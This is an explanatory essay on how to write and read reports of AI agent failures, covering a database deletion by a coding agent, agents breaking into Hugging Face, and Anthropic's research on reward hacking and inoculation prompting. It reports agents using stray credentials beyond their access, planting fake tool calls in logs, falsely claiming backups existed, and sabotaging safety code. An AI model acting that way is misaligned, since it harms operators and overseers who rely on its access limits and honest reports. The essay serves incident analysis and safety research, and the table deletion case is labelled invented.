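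Wording could do more harm among people who weren't involved, such as a manager at another firm who reads about a rogue agent and never checks the firm's own tokens. Press reports can also mislead such readers through factual errors. 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* says that Railway's post described "the new guardrails Cursor now uses", but the guardrails were Railway's. A Cursor customer who uses a different hosting company might conclude that the problem is solved.

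Repairs to the model or to Cursor got less attention. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic by the time Railway published its fixes, and the founder of PocketOS left the question of the model's responsibility for a later article. The companies may have been working on repairs privately. Still, the access problem got a quick public repair and the agent's behaviour didn't, which is the opposite of what critics of the word "rogue" would predict.

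### A systems problem or a learned tendency

Some engineers would examine the system around a model before looking for an explanation in the model's alignment. Haldar, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, calls that break-in more a systems problem than an alignment problem, and would "first look hard at the harness", meaning the scaffolding that gives the model its tools. Haldar would also prefer reports written like those of air-crash investigators. Haldar recommends keeping an agent's activity log where the agent can't write to it, because OpenAI's agents had put fake tool calls into their records to make their work look legitimate. Haldar also recommends monitoring network traffic in and out of the sandbox, which is standard practice for ordinary servers.

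OpenAI's agents had also reached accounts on other services, and Colin Shea-Blymyer, a researcher at Georgetown University, took a similar view of that access. *OpenAI Hugging Face hack* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as saying that this "wasn't so much a breach as the front door was left open". The article's headline compares the AI to a bear instead of a mastermind. This colourful comparison suggests a technical repair, because people who live near bears buy bins with locks.

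Such repairs are valuable because they work whatever the cause. Railway's 48-hour delay protects a customer from an AI agent, a faulty script, a tired engineer or a thief with a stolen token, and nobody has to work out why the command was sent. An engineer can also test the delay in a minute by deleting something and restoring it. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's usual instructions and software made such attacks far rarer, which also supports Haldar.

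But monitoring helps only if somebody acts on it, and OpenAI's staff let the test continue after the alert of 27 June. The company's first repair, rebuilding the server, was also the kind that follows from a systems reading, and it kept agents off the internet for only about a day once testing resumed. The rebuild did not change the training that had rewarded them for using such channels.

Descriptions purely in terms of permissions, such as "The server had an unpatched flaw" and "The token gave access to the whole account", were true but don't explain why the agents went looking for access. At PocketOS, an agent that lacked a working credential searched unrelated files until it found one. OpenAI's agents, whose models came from a different company than the PocketOS agent's, used credentials that people had left exposed online. Two incidents can't establish a general tendency, but they are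 a good reason to test for one. A tester could give several models a blocked task in a simulated system, leave a stray token in an unrelated file and count how often each model uses it.

If models do have such a tendency, it will appear wherever they are used. Railway's delay on deletions protects Railway's customers, but the same model also runs at other companies that have their own forgotten tokens and no such delay. Abdelwahab observes that agents that make a mistake tend to keep going, but treats this as a given that Railway has to design around. A host can do nothing else, but a developer can change the model itself. The steep fall in simulated attacks from Mythos 5 to its successor suggests how much difference that can make, even if part of that fall came from the newer model's suspicion that it was being tested.

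Haldar's advice puts the work in a sensible order, since limiting access takes hours and changing training takes much longer. But the diagnosis is incomplete because Haldar treats "systems" and "alignment" as competing explanations. In OpenAI's case, the training, the permissive set-up and the decision to resume testing all helped cause the attack, and removing any one of them might have prevented it.

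### Permission to cheat

Anthropic's November 2025 paper *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* provides the best evidence that a tendency can spread beyond the setting where a model learned it, and that an unobvious repair can limit the spread. The researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real coding exercises where they knew those tricks would work.

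The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. It also began to misbehave in ways the training had never rewarded. It cooperated with users who had harmful aims, and it pretended to share its developers' goals to hide other goals. When the researchers had it work on code for a safety project, it tried to sabotage the project in 12 per cent of runs. Engineers who had recorded the original fault as "The scoring program accepts fake solutions" would have repaired the scoring program but might not have checked the model for other problems.

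Ordinary safety training on chat conversations then made the model behave well in chat-like tests, but it continued to misbehave in agent tasks.

One repair that worked, called inoculation prompting, was to tell the model in its training instructions that cheating was acceptable in these exercises. The model still cheated at a rate above 99 per cent, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 per cent compared with training without that instruction.

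The proposed explanation is that a model learns from human writing that people who cheat when they shouldn't are also likely to lie and do harm, so rewarding it for forbidden cheating seems to strengthen all three. If the instructions permit the cheating, the same output no longer counts as a betrayal, and the reward strengthens little else. Anthropic compares this to the party game Mafia, in which players lie to their friends without anyone thinking them dishonest.

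Neither of the usual descriptions would have suggested this reframing. Someone who thinks only about permissions would close the loopholes in the exercises, which the researchers found also works, but the loopholes have to be found first. Someone who thinks the model has a bad character would forbid cheating more sternly, which leaves the damaging association in place if the model cheats anyway. To arrive at the reframing, it helps to ask a human-like question: what does the act mean to the model? Engineers could use human-like language to look for a repair, then report it in mechanistic language, in this case by saying that a line in the training input changes which other behaviours the reward makes more probable.

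The method doesn't stop the cheating itself, so it couldn't replace a secure sandbox or a better scorer. Another limit is that Anthropic's experiment began with a model that had received help in learning to cheat. In OpenAI's old training runs, agents earned rewards for breaking out of their set-up, which resembles the first half of the experiment. But nobody has shown that the attack on Hugging Face arose from the same kind of spread, or that reframing would have prevented it.

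This kind of repair might also hide a problem instead of removing it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) argues that common interventions can leave such misbehaviour in place but limit it to certain contexts. After the safety training in Anthropic's experiment, for example, the model passed the chat tests but failed the agent tasks. A developer who tries reframing would therefore need to test the model on long jobs with realistic obstacles, such as missing files and stray tokens. A company that deploys the model should still keep the live database password out of its reach.

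## How to write and read a failure report

A manager at another company can learn from the deletion of the customer table only if the report mentions the shared password. The best-known advice on writing about AI, however, is mostly about which words to use for the machine.

### The advice to journalists

On 23 September 2026, the Associated Press Stylebook, a writing guide that many newsrooms follow, posted on X that AI systems "do not think, feel, want or understand". It told writers to avoid language that gives these systems human characteristics, as Landymore (2026) reports in *AI Bros Are Having a Meltdown*.

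AP had added the rule three years earlier, in August 2023, along with ten AI terms, as Meir announced in *AI guidance, terms added to AP Stylebook*. One reason the AP Stylebook's *AI* guide gives is that the systems have no thoughts or feelings but can respond as if they did. It adds that the people who build the systems have biases and aims of their own.

Garance Burke, the AP reporter who led the writing, explained the rule to Tech Policy Press (Hendrix and Rand, *Choosing Our Words Carefully*, 2023). She said that human terms often overstate what AI models can do, and that audiences might be better served by learning that some of these systems guess the next word. She described consulting AP's own specialists and then outside experts, but did not mention testing the wording on readers. The rule therefore rests on expert judgement about the systems of 2023, and Burke expected it to change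 with the technology.

AP has since added an entry that defines AI agents as systems designed to act autonomously for a person or institution, and advises writers to explain what the agent is for (Roush, 2026, *AP Stylebook expands artificial intelligence entry*). So an AP reporter may write that an agent acted, but not that it wanted anything.

Three people who work for AI developers were among those who objected to the September post. Alan Rozenshtein of Anthropic doubted that a style book should make such confident metaphysical claims. He has a point, because AP's sentence, like Anil Seth's reply to Patel, does not distinguish between thinking and feeling.

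Someone who reads that an AI agent panicked can't tell how literally to take the word. Henry Shevlin of Google DeepMind argued that people often use mental words without meaning them literally, and pointed to an AP film review in which Optimus Prime, the robot hero of the Transformers films, mourns and loves. But that case is different because filmgoers know that Optimus Prime is invented.

Dean Ball of OpenAI (not the journalist who traced Grok's apology) replied that AI systems clearly think and understand. He called any definition of "think" flawed if it excludes systems that can solve Millennium Problems, a set of famous questions in mathematics. This is a good argument for using "think", but it doesn't support using "panicked", since skill at mathematics isn't evidence of fear.

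Anika Collier Navaroli sided with AP in *AI Can't Really 'Go Rogue'*, published in Columbia Journalism Review in October. She describes a young relative who got an iPad onto a hotel's wifi, having learned on an earlier holiday that the password was a surname and a room number. Nobody would say the child had escaped containment. The comparison is a good argument against the word "rogue", and it draws attention to the hotel's weak password. But Navaroli credits the child with pattern recognition and "a ton of motivation", so she is still using human-like language, though a restrained kind, when she explains an agent's behaviour by comparing the agent to a person with a motive.

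Navaroli's main worry is that companies use human-like language to avoid accountability for flaws they designed, and that journalists who borrow it make matters worse. The experiments on blame give this only weak support, but her advice doesn't depend on it. Following AP, she tells reporters to explain what the system does, how well it works, who built it and whom it could affect. In the Reuters Institute's *Focus on the humans, not the robots* (2023), Burke likewise urged reporters to look at the people who "develop and supervise these systems". A reporter would probably find out about the shared password by asking who was supervising the agent, but not by only crossing out "panicked".

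*How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization* (Bender and Inie, 2026) has the most detailed list of substitutes. It replaces "ChatGPT assisted students" with "the students used ChatGPT", "hallucination" with "undesirable output" and "goal" with "success condition". The first change makes the students the subject of the sentence. But "undesirable output" loses information, because it also covers a delete command sent to the wrong database, and an engineer needs to know whether the agent destroyed something or stated something false.

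### Reports without personal fault

Aviation has a longer tradition of writing about failure. Under ICAO's *Annex 13* (2024), the international standard for air accident investigation, the sole objective of a safety investigation is to prevent accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. American law applies the same principle to the National Transportation Safety Board. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Nature of investigation* describes the board's investigations as fact-finding proceedings with no opposing parties.

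Software engineers have adopted the idea in the blameless postmortem. Google's *Postmortem Culture* defines a postmortem as a written record of an incident, its impact, its causes, what people did to limit the damage and how they will stop it happening again. Google expects one after any data loss, which would include losing the customer table. The writer assumes that everyone involved meant well and did the right thing with the information they had. Google reasons that people who fear punishment hide problems, and that "you can't 'fix' people, but you can fix systems and processes".

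A blameless report still describes what people did. Google acknowledges that blameless postmortems are hard to write because a postmortem clearly identifies the actions that led to the incident. In a blameless report on the customer table, the writer would leave out the engineer's name, which would add nothing, but would say that the engineer had used one password for both databases. The writer would then ask why that had seemed reasonable. Perhaps the set-up instructions recommended it.

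Parts of this reasoning don't carry over to the agent. A developer can retrain a model, unlike an engineer's character, so an investigator has good reason to ask what is wrong with the model. The investigator also shouldn't assume that the agent meant well, since its aims are part of what the investigation should establish. A company could also misuse the method by writing "the agent went rogue," which looks blameless because it accuses no employee, but leaves the password unexplained. In aviation a state authority conducts the safety investigation, whereas a company usually writes its own postmortem.

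The evidence that blameless reports work comes mostly from experience. Google credits its postmortem culture with fewer outages, and a later Google chapter cites experience for the claim that blameless culture makes systems more reliable. Neither statement includes a comparison between teams that wrote such reports and similar teams that didn't.

In the one relevant experiment, *Accident Report Interpretation*, Heraghty, Dekker and Rae (2018) gave 93 construction company staff one of three reports about the same building-site accident. A worker had knocked a 3.8-kilogram tool off a bolt, and it fell 16 metres and landed near another crew without hurting anyone. The first report was the real one and focused on what the workers had failed to do. The second analysed the strengths and weaknesses of the working arrangements, and the third gave each worker's account in full. Each participant then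 proposed three remedies.

| Report | Remedies aimed at people | Requests for punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Focused on workers' errors | 28% | 4 |
| Focused on the system | 8% | 0 |
| Workers' own accounts | 5% | 0 |

One reader of the first report wanted the crew dismissed immediately, but nearly three quarters of the remedies its readers suggested concerned the system. The second and third reports contained facts that the first lacked, so the experiment can't separate the effect of style from the effect of information. The statistical test treated the remedies as independent although each person suggested about three, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

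The experiment measured which remedies people proposed, not whether those remedies would prevent another accident. No study found so far shows which form of report leads to better repairs, either on building sites or in AI agents.

### One deletion in four versions

Here is the deletion of the customer table in moral and emotional language:

> A rogue AI agent panicked and destroyed a company's customer records, then lied about a backup to hide what it had done.

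A writer who wanted to keep the explanation and drop the drama could use restrained intentional language:

> A coding agent told to clean up a test system deleted the live customer table, apparently because it mistook the live database for the test one. It then reported that a backup existed without checking.

A mechanistic version keeps to commands and outputs:

> After a request to remove leftover tables from a test system, the model output a command to connect to the live database, using a password from the settings file, and then the command DROP TABLE customers. The database accepted both. The model then output a sentence stating that a backup existed. No earlier command had queried the backups.

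The passive version is the shortest:

> The customer table was deleted during maintenance of the test system, and incorrect information was given about a backup.

| Version | What a reader learns | What it adds without evidence | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral and emotional | an agent did serious damage, and its statement about a backup was false | defiance, fear and an intention to deceive | the request, and so the likely mix-up |
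| Restrained intentional | the request, the deletion and a cause that an engineer can test | nothing, if "apparently" stays in | how the agent could reach the live database |
| Mechanistic | the sequence of commands, and where the password was | nothing | why the model chose that database, and whether it would do so again |
| Passive | a table is gone and somebody received wrong information | nothing | the agent, and everyone who gave it access |

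The passive version contains no human-like language or false statements, but it tells the reader least about responsibility. A reader who doesn't know that an agent was involved won't ask who gave it the password. Research on news coverage of police killings suggests that such wording affects judgements of blame. *Officer-Involved* (Moreno-Medina, Ouss and colleagues, 2025) found that American television news used the passive and similar constructions more often for killings by police than for killings by civilians. In the paper's online experiment, people who read the vaguer wording were less likely to hold the officers morally responsible or to demand penalties, especially when the victim was unarmed.

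None of the four versions includes the fact that an engineer had used one password for both databases, or that the company had never switched backups on. Those facts aren't in the log, so a writer who works only from the log will miss them, however carefully they choose their verbs. Removing human-like words therefore doesn't by itself show the company's responsibility, but adding one sentence would: "The company used the same password for its test and live databases and had no backups." With that sentence, even the version about a panicking rogue would be more useful to a manager at another company than the mechanistic version without it.

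### A form that a reader can check

*Report writing for RAIB* (Stuart Johnson, 2017) explains the template that Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch uses to separate the causes of an accident. The immediate cause is whatever directly produced the accident. Causal factors are those whose removal would have prevented it, and underlying factors lie in management, organisation or regulation. If investigators are unsure whether a factor played a part, they write that it "probably" or "possibly" did.

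A report on an agent's failure needs a layer that describes what the model tends to do, which rail reports lack. The form below has six questions. The case, the replay results and the repairs are all invented.

| Question | Answer for the customer table | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| What did the agent do? | It deleted the live customer table at 09:14:31, then stated that a backup existed. There was none. | inspect the database and the backup settings |
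| Who gave the instruction and the access? | An employee asked it to tidy the test system. An engineer had set one password for both databases. | read the request and the settings file |
| What do the logs show? | It connected to the live database, sent the delete command eleven seconds later and never queried the backups. The company did not save a reasoning trace. | read a log that the agent could not edit |
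| What tendency do investigators suspect, and how did they test it? | It may mistake an unlabelled live database for a test one. In replays it deleted the table in 31 of 40 runs without a label, and in 4 of 40 with the label "LIVE". | repeat the replays |
| Who could have prevented it? | The engineer, with separate passwords. The tool's developer, with a compulsory confirmation for deletions. Managers could have limited the loss with backups. | ask who controlled each setting |
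| What has changed? | The databases have separate passwords, and the company has restored a table from its new backups. The developer has not changed the agent. | try the old password; restore another table |

The answer about prevention separates the deletion from the loss because they have different causes. If the live database had had its own password, the connection would have failed and the table would have survived, so the shared password is a causal factor in the rail investigators' sense. Backups wouldn't have prevented the deletion, but they would have allowed the table to be restored. A report that lists "no backups" as the cause of the deletion could lead a company to buy backups but keep the shared password.

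Human-like wording belongs mainly in the fourth row, next to the test that supports it. "Mistake" is reasonable there because labelling the database changed what the agent did. The agent still made four deletions despite the label, so labelling isn't a sufficient repair. Anything the agent wrote about its own motives goes in the row for logs, quoted with the question that prompted it, because it needs checking like any other self-report.

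Johnson warns that many people read only the summary, and that press reports are likely to draw on it. The summary should therefore include what access the agent had as well as what it did: "A coding agent deleted our live customer table using a password that we had also set for the test system, and we had no backups."

The same questions help a reader judge existing reports. Much of the Replit coverage answered the first question but then repeated the agent's word "panicked" where it should have given a tested tendency. METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in details what the agents wrote, but its agreed scope left out how OpenAI responded. Where an answer is missing, Hendrix and Rand describe a useful principle, one of those Emily Tucker of Georgetown Law drew up for her research centre, that writers should identify what they can't find out because a company or government has not been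 open about it. Readers can then see from an empty row who holds the missing record.

### What strict avoidance costs

A writer who avoids all human-like language needs more words. The mechanistic version of the deletion has 58 words, the restrained version 34 and the dramatic one 22. Bender and Inie concede that their substitutes can be longer and a little clunky, but reply that people should stop and think about what the technology does. Their reply works for an investigation report, whose readers have time, but not for an engineer who has to warn a colleague during an incident. The engineer can say "It's trying every password it can find" in seconds, and the colleague will know what to lock.

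That warning is also a prediction, and some substitute wordings leave it out. A writer who replaces "goal" with "success condition" can no longer describe an agent that pursues something other than what its scorer rewards. The agents that attacked Hugging Face are an example, since they could already have met the test's success condition.

Strictly avoiding human terms can also make a learned tendency look like a single malfunction. Davis argues in *AI needs a new vocabulary*, a trade column for journalists, that human terms can exaggerate the threat from AI. But a flat list of commands can understate it. "The model output a command to submit malicious code" is true of Mythos 5 in the British test, but it doesn't show how persistently the model attacked in the replays. Burke's phrase about guessing the next word also understates the threat when the system can break into a server.

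A mechanistic report can include frequencies, as supporters of avoidance can point out. "In 25 of 25 replays, the model output further attack commands" describes the tendency without ascribing a motive. A writer who has replays to count can therefore avoid human-like language and still describe the tendency. Most journalists have no replays, and for them "the agent kept trying to get the code accepted" is a fair description of the log that also lets readers know what to expect if nobody stops the agent.
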